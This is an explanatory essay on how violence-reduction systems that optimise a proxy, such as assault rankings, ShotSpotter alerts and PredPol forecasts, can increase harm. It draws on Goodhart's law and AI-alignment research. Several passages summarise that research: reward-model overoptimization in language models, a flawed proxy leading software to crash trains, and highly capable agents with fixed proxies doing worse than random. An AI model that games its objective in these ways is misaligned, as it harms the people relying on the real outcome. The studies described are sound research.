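# Violence-reduction systems that increase harm: how optimising a proxy can reverse the intended effect

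## What violence-reduction systems measure, and what it means for one to make violence worse

A violence-reduction system is a way of using numbers to decide what to do about violence. It consists of a measure or prediction, a rule that turns the number into a decision, and the action that follows. Police departments use such systems to place patrols, judges consult risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and armies have used counts of enemy dead to judge whether a campaign is working. Critics usually ask whether these systems are accurate or fair, but we can also ask whether a system leaves people in more danger than they would have faced without it, even while the number it tracks improves.

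Suppose a city of 500,000 people wants fewer residents hurt in the street. Each Monday a police analyst ranks the city's streets by the number of assaults recorded there in the past month. A standing order assigns two extra officers to walk each of the top ten streets every evening until the next ranking. The ranking is the measure, the top-ten order is the decision rule, and the patrol is the action. Any one of these can fail while the other two work. The ranking may identify the wrong streets. The cut-off at ten may leave out an eleventh street that is just as dangerous. The patrols may prevent few assaults even if the ranking is accurate, because most of the assaults happen indoors.

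### Why the city counts something else

The *true outcome* is what a system exists to improve, here the number of people hurt. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, here recorded assaults. The city has decent reasons for using a proxy: violence is rare, officials never learn about much of it, and reliable figures arrive late.

In *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, a report on the US government's annual survey of crime victims, Tapp and Coen (2025) estimated that 1.45% of people aged 12 or older suffered a violent crime at least once in 2024. The survey counts threats and minor assaults as violent crimes. Murder is far rarer, with a national rate of 4.1 per 100,000 people in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). At that rate, the invented city would have about 20 murders a year across several thousand streets. Assaults are common enough for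 an analyst to rank the streets by them, but nearly all the streets would tie at zero in a ranking by murders.

Police never learn of much of the violence that happens. Tapp and Coen estimate that police learned of about 48% of violent victimizations in 2024, and only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Victims don't report because they fear reprisal, don't want to get the offender into trouble, think the police couldn't or wouldn't help, or consider the matter private or trivial. The share reported also varies from year to year. For robbery, the estimate rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. Some of that jump may be noise, because the 2024 figures came from about half the usual sample. But if reporting did change that much, recorded robberies would rise by about 70% even if the actual number of robberies stayed the same.

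A victim survey can count crimes that were not reported to the police, but the 2024 estimates rest on a sample of 109,341 people across the whole country, far too few to rank the streets of one city. They also leave out homicide, because the survey relies on interviews with victims. National figures are also slow. Watford notes in *New federal data reinforces nationwide drop in crime since pandemic peak* that crime data often lag by months or even years. The FBI released its 2025 totals in August 2026, whereas the police department's own log of assaults is ready the next morning.

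A proxy is not a problem in itself. A street with forty recorded assaults a month is very probably more dangerous than one with two, and that is useful for the city to know. Problems can start when someone tries to lower the number.

### Optimisation, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

*Optimisation* means choosing actions to make a quantity as high or as low as possible. In machine learning, designers write an objective function, a formula that scores the software's performance, and training adjusts the software step by step to improve the score. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, observed that designers typically have to settle for "a simplified proxy of what they really want". They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy written into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does).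 In the invented city, these might be, respectively, fewer people hurt, fewer recorded assaults, and officers talking victims out of filing reports.

The optimiser can be a person as well as a program. Rudner and Toner give the example of managers who want staff to understand a subject and so require them to attend a yearly training session, which employees sit through but mostly ignore. A precinct commander whose promotion depends on the assault count is an optimiser in the same sense as software that picks patrol routes to minimise that count. But the commander has more ways to lower the count, such as recording an assault as a disturbance, which software that only picks routes cannot do.

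The best-known warning about optimising a proxy comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled its origin in his work as an economist at the Bank of England. In research published in 1970, he had found that the amount of money people in Britain held bore a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank credit, because a stable relation would let it control money growth through interest rates alone. After the new policy appeared in 1971, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew in 1972 and 1973 far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

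Goodhart attributed much of the problem to the change of regime itself, though critics blamed lax policy. He thought the change mattered because banks now competed for deposits by offering better interest, which altered the behaviour behind the old figures. He also noticed that, across developed countries in those years, the least stable measure of money was almost always the one the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In Britain, a narrower measure that the Bank had not favoured stayed stable.

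He worked this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Goodhart's law*, in the original wording given in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

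The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a related conclusion from studying social programmes, and had done so earlier, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). *Campbell's law*, which he set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, Soviet factories made the largest nails when their targets were set by weight, and the smallest when they were set by number. In another, contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. He also cited police figures. Seidman and Couzens,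 in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, a study of crime reporting under political pressure, judged that such statistics do not measure the amount of crime adequately and are affected by how people use them.

Neither law implies that violence will rise. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was used to represent. Recorded assaults may no longer track injuries, for example, which leaves the city without a reliable measure but might do no harm beyond the waste. Under Campbell's law, the pressure to improve a number also damages the activity it describes, as when a teacher drills test items and leaves the subject untaught. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general case as using a metric to the point where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", a distinction that matters a great deal for a system meant to reduce violence.

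### Perverse incentives and the cobra bounty

A *perverse incentive* is a reward or penalty whose results work against its designers' intentions. The standard illustration is a story about colonial India that textbooks repeat as history, on very little evidence. In the story, British officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the money. When the officials cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their stock, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

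Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the rumour that people bred cobras for a government reward to the Madras Presidency, where in 1872 the government began paying two annas for each venomous snake. The monthly count rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873. Facing a bill of £15,728 for the year, the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. That September, a British newspaper reported that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras for the reward, but in the same sentence doubted this because wild snakes were so plentiful. By 1877 officials in Bombay treated breeding as the obvious result of any higher payment, but cited no case. Ten years later the Bombay government asked the local natural history society about it, and the society's secretary called breeding in confinement "highly improbable".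 Villagers did sometimes keep eggs they had found until they hatched, to see whether the snakes would qualify for the reward. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001.

The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or of a prosecution. That does not prove that nobody bred cobras, and the society, which rescues snakes and wants the term retired, is not neutral. Even proof of breeding would not show that the bounty backfired. That would require knowing how many cobras, or how many deaths from snakebite, India would have had without the bounty. Joseph Fayrer, the leading medical authority on snakebite at the time, called the official figures for these deaths "very imperfect".

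### Reversal, null effect and side harm

Suppose that without the patrol system, 1,000 people in the invented city would be injured in street violence over the coming year. If 900 are injured with the system in place, it has worked. If 1,100 are, the result is a *reversal*, meaning that the true outcome is worse than it would have been without the system. If the figure is close to 1,000, the result is a *null effect*, meaning no detectable change in either direction. The system may still have had a small effect. Chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 1,000 by about 30 up or down (the square root of the count, if the incidents are independent), so a system that prevented or caused ten injuries would look the same as one that did nothing.

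A *side harm* is a harm other than the one the system is meant to reduce. If the patrols stop 3,000 people who have done nothing wrong, those stops are a harm whether 900, 1,000 or 1,100 people are injured. A city might reasonably scrap a system that prevented 100 injuries but caused 3,000 wrongful stops, though not because the system had increased violence. Which harms count as side harms depends on how the city defines the true outcome. If the aim is fewer people hurt by anyone, injuries that officers cause during the stops belong in the main count.

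We can't tell these cases apart by counting recorded assaults, because the count could fall by a fifth in every one of them. This could happen, for instance, if residents of the ten streets grew tired of the police and stopped calling them.

Campbell opened his paper with the remark that planned projects do not always have their intended effects, and that often nobody can tell whether they did. To say that a system made violence worse is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The year before the launch is a poor substitute, because murder rates can change sharply for other reasons. In the FBI's figures, the US murder rate rose from 5.0 per 100,000 in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020, and fell from 6.0 in 2023 to 4.1 in 2025. In a city that followed the national trend, a system with no effect would have seemed to raise the murder rate by about a third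 in its first year if launched in January 2020, and to cut it by about a third within two years if launched in January 2024.

A rise in violence after a launch therefore does not prove that the system made violence worse. If injuries in the invented city rose from 900 to 1,000 but would have reached 1,100 without the patrols, the system prevented 100 of them. A system can also increase violence while the total falls. If injuries fell from 1,000 to 900 but other causes alone would have brought them down to 800, the system added 100.

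The fair comparison for a ranking system is the older practice it replaced. Without the system, officers would still have patrolled, probably where a sergeant thought best. A ranking system can do worse than the sergeant's choices and still do better than no policing at all.

A system that optimises a proxy can make violence worse in several ways. It can neglect whatever the proxy doesn't measure, as when it concentrates officers on ten streets and leaves the rest of the city without patrols. Its data can come to reflect its own activity, as when patrols find assaults where they patrol and the next ranking sends them back there. A prediction can change the life of the person it concerns, which was a worry about the Chicago police list of people considered likely to shoot or be shot. A target can reward officials for harmful acts, including killing. Even when the measure is good, the intervention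 can cause harm if it injures or provokes the people it reaches.

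## When maximising a proxy makes the true outcome worse

The simplest way for a proxy to do harm is through neglect. Officers have a fixed number of hours, and time spent on work the proxy measures can't be spent on work it omits. This neglect doesn't always reverse the intended effect, because people may still end up safer if the measured work matters much more than the rest. Researchers in artificial intelligence and philosophy have recently tried to state exactly when people don't end up safer.

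### A budget and an incomplete count

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about many things and a robot that acts for them with instructions covering only some of those things. The mathematics applies equally to a city and its police force.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each *feature* people care about, such as the hours officers spend investigating shootings. More of any feature is better, other things equal, and each feature has a minimum value. A *true utility* function scores the whole list. Each feature uses limited resources, so only states within the resource limit are possible. The proxy is a score based on only some of the features. An optimiser changes the state bit by bit, always within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

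Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every uncounted feature ends at its floor. Suppose the proxy counts street stops and has reached its maximum while officers still spend some time investigating shootings, which it doesn't count. Cutting the investigations slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free part of the budget. Spending that part on more stops would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum. The same argument applies to any uncounted feature still above its floor, so the process can't settle until all of them have reached it.

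Investigations can lose funding because they share a budget with stops, even if nobody dislikes them. The proof assumes that the optimiser can adjust each feature separately and will keep pursuing gains, however small. If stops depended on good investigations, a force trying to maximise stops would have a reason to keep some detectives.

Driving an uncounted feature to its minimum doesn't necessarily do serious harm. Few people would mind, for example, if the feature were the shine on the patrol cars. To show when neglect does become harmful, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that they call *compactness*. For any level of true utility, however low, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and bounded, meaning that it doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction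 makes it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this would hold, since each further unit of a feature then adds less utility for the resources it uses.

They show that compactness holds exactly when the following guarantee does. For any level of utility, any proxy that leaves something out and any feature it leaves out, maximising the proxy will eventually push true utility to that level or below if the feature's floor is low enough. In their example, a company ranks online posts and values four things equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the company puts in its proxy, total value eventually falls below its starting level.

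### Worse than the best, or worse than the start

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the proof about floors but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, true utility is the sum of two features, x and y, and the proxy counts only x. Neither feature can go below zero, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be no more than 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if the world started at x = 3 and y = 3, but a rise from 4 if it started at x = 2 and y = 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak a condition to separate harm from improvement. The theorem guarantees harm only when the floor is low enough, and here the floor at zero limits the damage.

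It is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the same utility with an S-shaped curve so that it lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the optimiser ends up in the same corner, but compactness no longer holds. This objection matters a good deal for violence, because the number of people shot in a city is limited by its population.

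Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable state has at least one uncounted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best outcome, because it pushes every uncounted feature to its floor. *Actual Balance* is more demanding. It requires that some uncounted feature is above its floor today, and that every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they were. To apply this condition, a city only has to judge whether, for example, a world with no investigations would be worse than the present one, without putting a number on utility.

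Neth measures the damage in two corresponding ways, both of which subtract the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* subtracts it from the utility of the best achievable state, and *actual proxy loss* subtracts it from the utility of the starting state. In his example the best achievable utility is about 6.6, so the ideal loss is about 2.4 whatever the starting state. The actual loss is 1.75 from the better starting point and −0.25, a small gain, from the worse one. Only a positive actual loss is a reversal, and only if the starting state is a fair guide to what would have happened without the system.

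### A force with 100 hours

A hypothetical police force has 100 officer-hours a week to divide between street stops and investigating shootings. Headquarters counts the stops but not the investigations. If x hours go to stops and y to investigations, the force prevents 4√x + 6√y shootings a year. The square roots mean that both activities have diminishing returns, so the first weekly hour of stops prevents four shootings a year and the hundredth prevents about 0.2. The force starts with 10 hours of stops, and headquarters asks for more.

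| Hours on stops | Hours on investigations | Shootings prevented | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 69.6 | – |
| 31 | 69 | 72.1 | +2.5 |
| 57 | 43 | 69.5 | about 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 62.6 | −7.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 40.0 | −29.6 |

Headquarters is right at first, because moving one hour from investigations to stops prevents about 0.6 shootings and allows about 0.3 that investigations would have prevented. With each hour moved, the first number falls and the second rises, until they are equal at about 31 hours of stops. Each hour beyond that increases shootings, although the total stays below its starting level until 57 hours and exceeds it after that. The count of stops rises throughout, so it doesn't show either turning point.

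A pilot would not have revealed the problem. If the force had tried 20 hours of stops and carefully measured shootings, it would have found about two more shootings prevented each year and sensibly recommended expanding the stops. Capping stops at 31 hours, or changing the proxy at that point, would avoid the harm, but someone would have to measure shootings to identify that point.

At 100 hours of stops, the force prevents 32.1 fewer shootings than the best achievable figure and 29.6 fewer than it did at the start. Suppose the formula were instead 6√x + √y, so that stops matter much more. The force would then begin by preventing 28.5 shootings and end, with no investigations at all, by preventing 60. That is over 31 more than at the start and less than one short of the best achievable figure, 60.8. The proxy, the budget and the neglect of investigations are the same in both cases, but the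 value of the neglected work differs, and usually nobody has measured that value.

Neth concedes that his results concern the long run and don't show how quickly harm occurs. Real forces also seldom push a target to its limit, because union contracts, judges and angry residents constrain them. The model is more useful for identifying what a target puts at risk than for predicting that any particular force will reach 57 hours.

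### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Competition for a budget is only one reason a proxy can stop working. In a 2018 paper on variants of Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the reasons into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. None of them makes harm inevitable. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

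*Regressional Goodhart* comes from an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. When a department picks the ten streets with the most recorded assaults last month, it picks some that are dangerous and some that just had a bad month. Next month the unlucky ones will look ordinary, and the patrols will seem to have had less to prevent than the ranking suggested. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as the easiest form to beat, because a statistician can allow for the noise. If real differences between streets account for three-quarters of the variation in the records, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a street 20 assaults above average in the records is on average 15 above in reality. The benefit is smaller than the records suggest, but patrols still go to streets that are more dangerous on average than streets chosen at random.

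Whether maximising a proxy makes the true outcome worse depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a measure equal to the goal plus an error. They found only a weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors followed a bell curve. When extreme errors were common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal became negatively correlated among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In the bell-curve case, choosing ever higher scores still yields ever higher values of the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error. They call this benign, even though the correlation among the highest scores fades to zero. They also built a case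 in which extreme errors are common and tend to occur with low values of the goal. In that case, selecting harder on the measure drives the goal towards its minimum.

Suppose a police department ranks streets by recorded assaults to decide where to patrol, and it logs every assault reported from an emergency room at the hospital's address. The hospital's street would top the ranking every month, even though guards stand at the hospital door. If enough entries were wrong in this way, patrols that followed the ranking would go to safer streets than patrols sent on a sergeant's hunch, and switching to the ranking could lead to more deaths. So regressional failure usually makes the true outcome less good than the proxy predicted, but it can make the outcome worse than it was before when the largest errors are much bigger than the real differences between streets.

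*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which the correlation held. In the example of the 100-hour force, an analyst who compared forces spending between 10 and 30 hours on stops would correctly find that, among those forces, more stops went with fewer shootings. But at 80 hours, more stops go with more shootings. This variant can easily reverse the intended effect, and Demski and Garrabrant think it is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply at a scale nobody has tried.

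Adding the missing features to the proxy doesn't remove this danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves results about proxies that score the whole state of the world but get some states wrong. In its illustration, software controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings between them. The software scores three settings as the operators would but gives the top score to the fourth, where the trains collide, so a strong optimiser crashes the trains. The paper shows that in a finite world with no perfect state, a proxy can lead a strong optimiser to the worst state by getting only one state wrong. Most single errors wouldn't do this, because they wouldn't give the worst state the top score. The paper also shows that more errors are needed when people would regard more states as perfect.

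Whether maximising a proxy makes the true outcome worse also depends on how capable the optimiser is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which an extremely capable agent with a fixed proxy does worse than one acting at random, while an agent with suitably limited abilities does better than the starting point. They study superintelligent software that can search a vast range of strategies. A police department is a much weaker optimiser, which is one reason to expect many flawed police targets to waste resources or bring a modest benefit.

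*Causal Goodhart* arises when a proxy is correlated with the goal but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Neighbourhoods with few emergency calls about gunfire tend to have few shootings, because shootings cause calls. A department that reduced calls by asking residents not to report loud bangs would improve its figures without reducing shootings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of language models trained against an imperfect score, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) expected this variant to look much like the regressional kind, with the score improving but not the quality. The outcome gets worse if the intervention itself does harm, for example if a wounded person lies in the street for longer because neighbours followed the department's advice.

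*Adversarial Goodhart* requires someone with their own aims. Officers who record assaults as disturbances make the measure less accurate, but if patrols and investigations continue as before, nobody is more likely to be hurt. A gang that phones in false reports from one side of town to draw patrols away from an attack on the other is using the measure to make violence easier. Gaming a proxy can increase harm when the people doing it benefit from the harm, or when doing harm is the easiest way to change the number.

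### Sensors and emergency calls in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a real system in which the same officers have to divide their time between work that is counted and work that isn't. Microphones on buildings and lampposts pick up bangs, software estimates where they came from, and a human reviewer at the company, now called SoundThinking, decides whether to alert the police. The system is appealing because, by one estimate, people report only about 12% of gunfire. Chicago switched the sensors on in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Dispatchers treated each alert as Priority 1, the class they use for emergency calls about immediate threats to life, and officers had to search within 25 metres of the estimated location for victims, witnesses and shell casings.

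*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) found that in districts with sensors, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. Officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

The August 2024 working paper by Topper and Ferrazares gives a fuller account, covering 3.58 million Priority 1 calls from 2016 to 2022. Because districts received their sensors at different times, the economists could use a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in each district after its start date with the change over the same period in districts without sensors. This gives the right answer if response times in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths, and they showed no clear sign of diverging in the year before the sensors arrived. Dispatch took about 64 seconds longer,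 against an average of just under five minutes, and officers arrived about 104 seconds later, against an average of about 13 minutes. Only about 3% of calls led to an arrest to begin with, so a 9% fall means roughly one fewer arrest for every 400 calls.

The delays are consistent with a shortage of officers. Alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day across the city, which took up about 75 officer-hours. On days when a district had fewer officer-hours than usual, the time to dispatch rose by 27%, compared with 14% on better-staffed days. During the day shift, when alerts were fewest, officers arrived hardly any later than before. Each extra alert in a district added about six seconds to that day's average dispatch time. Topper and Ferrazares calculate that the city would have needed 36% more officers to remove the delay in arrival, which in the model corresponds to a budget large enough to remove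 the trade-off.

I would put most weight on the dispatch delay, which grows with the number of alerts on a given day and has complete data. The arrival figures are less reliable because officers failed to log an arrival time for about 45% of the calls. The city also opened data centres for its district commanders at around the same time as the sensors, on average 73 days apart, but the delays remained after the economists accounted for the centres. When they dropped the ten districts that never had sensors, the estimates stayed positive but became less precise.

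SoundThinking rejects the charge in *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to an activist group. The company argues that sensors reveal gunfire nobody had reported, which raises demand for officers, and that dispatchers rightly make less urgent calls wait. The first part of this argument matches the mechanism Topper and Ferrazares describe. The second part doesn't explain their main results, because the delayed calls there were Priority 1, the same class as the alerts.

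The company's case is stronger on gunfire itself. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, it lists six studies in which police responded faster to alerts than to calls, or faster once the sensors were on. In Kansas City, for instance, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first call. The gain in Chicago is disputed. Police figures based on officers' own logs put it at more than two minutes, but the South Side Weekly reported that researchers using GPS data from patrol cars found a gain of only about ten seconds.

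A second comparison became possible when Chicago shut the system down in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that Priority 1 responses then became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. SoundThinking objects that the analysis leaves out gunshot calls and compares a summer with a winter, and that the difference between the two sets of areas is only 2.2 minutes. These are fair criticisms of a simple before-and-after map. The company also says the same seasonal swing happens every year, but gives no figures from an earlier winter. The shutdown results support the earlier study, but only weakly.

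None of this shows that violence rose. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the numbers of gun crime victims, gun arrests or solved gun crimes after the sensors arrived. Northeastern University's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter* describes separate research in Chicago and Kansas City, which found that evidence recovery improved but gun crime did not fall. SoundThinking cites a study from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, in which aggravated assaults and homicides fell by 24% in the area with sensors, but the company has also called reducing gun violence the "wrong expectation" for its product.

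The sensors may have saved lives without preventing any shootings. Researchers at the University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. According to SoundThinking, they found that the share of victims who died was about four percentage points lower on the side with sensors (the overall death rate was 17%). If that difference held for all 2,124 shootings in those districts in 2023, the sensors would have saved about 85 lives that year. The researchers estimated a roughly three-in-four chance that the technology saves lives on this scale, well short of the usual standard of proof. According to Techdirt's *Yet Another Study Shows ShotSpotter Can't Fight Crime*, Topper said that the study "needs more vetting" because few shootings happen close enough to a boundary to compare.

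People with other emergencies waited longer for police. *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (2023), an earlier draft by Topper and Ferrazares, reported that arrests for domestic battery fell by 14%. It also reported tentative signs of fewer injuries among victims in gun-related calls, and couldn't rule out more injuries in the other calls. If Chicago's aim was fewer people shot, the evidence supports no effect on shootings, and the slower help for other emergencies was a side harm. If the aim was fewer people hurt by violence of any kind, the delays affect the main outcome, but nobody has yet measured how many injuries they caused.

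## Police forecasts that learn from police activity

ShotSpotter's microphones pick up gunfire whether or not an officer is nearby. Other police systems learn from records that officers create, which partly reflect where officers were looking. Software that sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime can therefore create a *feedback loop*, in which the system's actions affect the data it uses for later decisions.

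Critics have worried about this loop mainly in *place-based predictive policing*, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen in the next shift, day or month. Some departments have also scored people, as Chicago did with its list of likely shooters and victims. Place-based forecasting draws on theories that crime is spread unevenly across society, as law professor Andrew Ferguson explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). It spread quickly in the United States. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* cites a 2014 survey in which 38% of police departments said they already used the technology and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years.

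### How the software ranks the map

PredPol, the best-known product, adapts a method from seismology. Earthquakes set off aftershocks, and a burglary likewise seems to raise the chance of another one close by in the following days. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that Los Angeles police tested. The software divides the map into squares 150 metres wide and calculates a score for each:

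expected crimes per day = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ωd)

μ is the square's usual crime rate, estimated from the past 365 days. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the square, where d is the number of days since it happened. On average, one crime sets off θ further crimes, and ω controls how fast the boost fades. Suppose a square usually has one crime every 100 days, so μ is 0.01, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.018, which nearly triples the score, and the boost then halves roughly every week.

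Each morning the software ranked the squares and put the top 20 for each shift on a map, which officers received at roll call. Commanders told them to use any spare time to "get in the box" and left the tactics to them. Visits averaged about 20 minutes.

The choice of data affects the feedback loop more than the formula does. Burglary victims usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but hardly anyone reports their own drug use, so drug records depend heavily on where officers look. The Los Angeles trial used only burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which police mostly hear about from victims. A system in Shreveport, Louisiana, also used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. HunchLab, which Philadelphia tested, could combine crime records with data such as the locations of schools and bus stops, household incomes and the day of the week.

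### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, measured this dependence in Oakland, California, by comparing police records with an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics, to estimate how many people in each area used drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard as in the rest of the city. Most residents of both areas had low incomes and were not white.

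They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have directed police towards black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, and towards people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. PredPol has stressed that its software uses no data on race, but excluding race doesn't prevent this disparity because the records of where police made arrests already reflect it.

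Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop to the simulation, which had so far used fixed records. They assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in any square the software flagged, and fed those extra crimes into the next day's forecast. Over the simulated year, the software predicted a growing share of crime in the squares it was already flagging.

The comparison of arrests with drug use is the stronger part of the study. The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime, but doesn't measure how much they find. The comparison also has weaknesses, because it applies national survey answers to one city and counts drug users, while police also arrest dealers. Dealing may well be more concentrated than use, which could explain some of the gap.

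Oakland's police turned the technology down, so officers never patrolled using these forecasts. A common objection is that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports. That answers the objection as worded, but the loop depends on who discovered the crime. A report that an officer writes after finding drugs in someone's pocket depends on the patrol just as much as an arrest does. The Markup (2021) later found that PredPol's actual predictions fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

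### Two districts and an urn

Computer scientists have reduced the loop to an urn model, in which a jar holds one ball for every crime on record, red for the East district and blue for the West. Each day the force draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. A district with 60% of the balls therefore gets 60% of the patrols on average. Only crimes that patrols find enter the record.

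Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime and the jar starts with one ball of each colour. The long-run split of patrols depends on luck in the early draws. Every split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. A longer starting record protects against this. If the jar started with 100 balls of each colour, each district's long-run share would almost certainly be between 40% and 60%.

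If the East has slightly more crime, patrols drift towards it. For example, a patrol might find a crime 24% of the time in the East and 20% of the time in the West. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would put about 55% of them in the East. When the force splits 100 patrols evenly, they find 12 crimes in the East and 10 in the West, so the East gets more patrols next time. Once the East has 75 of the 100 patrols, they find 18 crimes there and the other 25 find 5 in the West. Recorded crime is then more than three times as high in the East, although the true rate is only a fifth higher. In the long run, the East's share of patrols approaches 100%.

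How long this takes depends on how long old records count toward the forecast. The table shows the East's share of patrols, ignoring chance variation, for a force that sends out 100 patrols a month and starts with ten recorded crimes in each district.

| Time since the start | All records count | Only last month's records count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 6 months | 59% | 75% |
| 1 year | 62% | 90% |
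| 3 years | 66% | 99.9% |
| 10 years | 71% | almost 100% |

If a force never discarded a record, one district's share would still be only about 78% after a century, because each new discovery is a smaller fraction of the total. So the mathematical result that one district eventually gets nearly everything can be true but matter little in practice. PredPol's method falls between the two columns because it uses a year of records and weights recent crimes more heavily.

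Ranking places can speed the process up. If the force sent every patrol to whichever district had more recorded crimes, a district that led by one crime would keep getting every patrol, because the other district would never get a patrol that could add to its record. A list of the top 20 squares is closer to this rule than to drawing balls from a jar. In the Southwest division that Mohler and colleagues studied, 62% of the software's squares were still on its list 30 days later, compared with 3% of those a human analyst chose. This persistence doesn't prove there is a loop, since some streets do have more burglaries year after year.

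*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared algorithms on a model of Baltimore. Its maps show a similar drift, with patrols spread less evenly between neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day.

### Correcting the record

The urn model has a simple correction. When a patrol finds a crime, the force adds a ball with a probability equal to the other district's current share of patrols. Suppose the East has 90 of 100 patrols. They find 21.6 crimes on average, and the force adds balls for a tenth of them, or 2.16. The ten patrols in the West find 2 crimes on average, and the force adds balls for nine-tenths of them, or 1.8. The ratio of additions is now 1.2 to 1, which matches the true crime rates, and it would be the same at any other split of patrols. The East's share of patrols therefore drifts back towards 55%.

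In effect, the correction replaces the number of crimes found with the number found per patrol. A department could do the same by dividing the number of crimes patrols found in each area by the hours officers spent there, provided it knew which recorded crimes came from patrols. It would also have to keep sending some patrols to every area, because where there are no patrols, there are no patrol findings to adjust.

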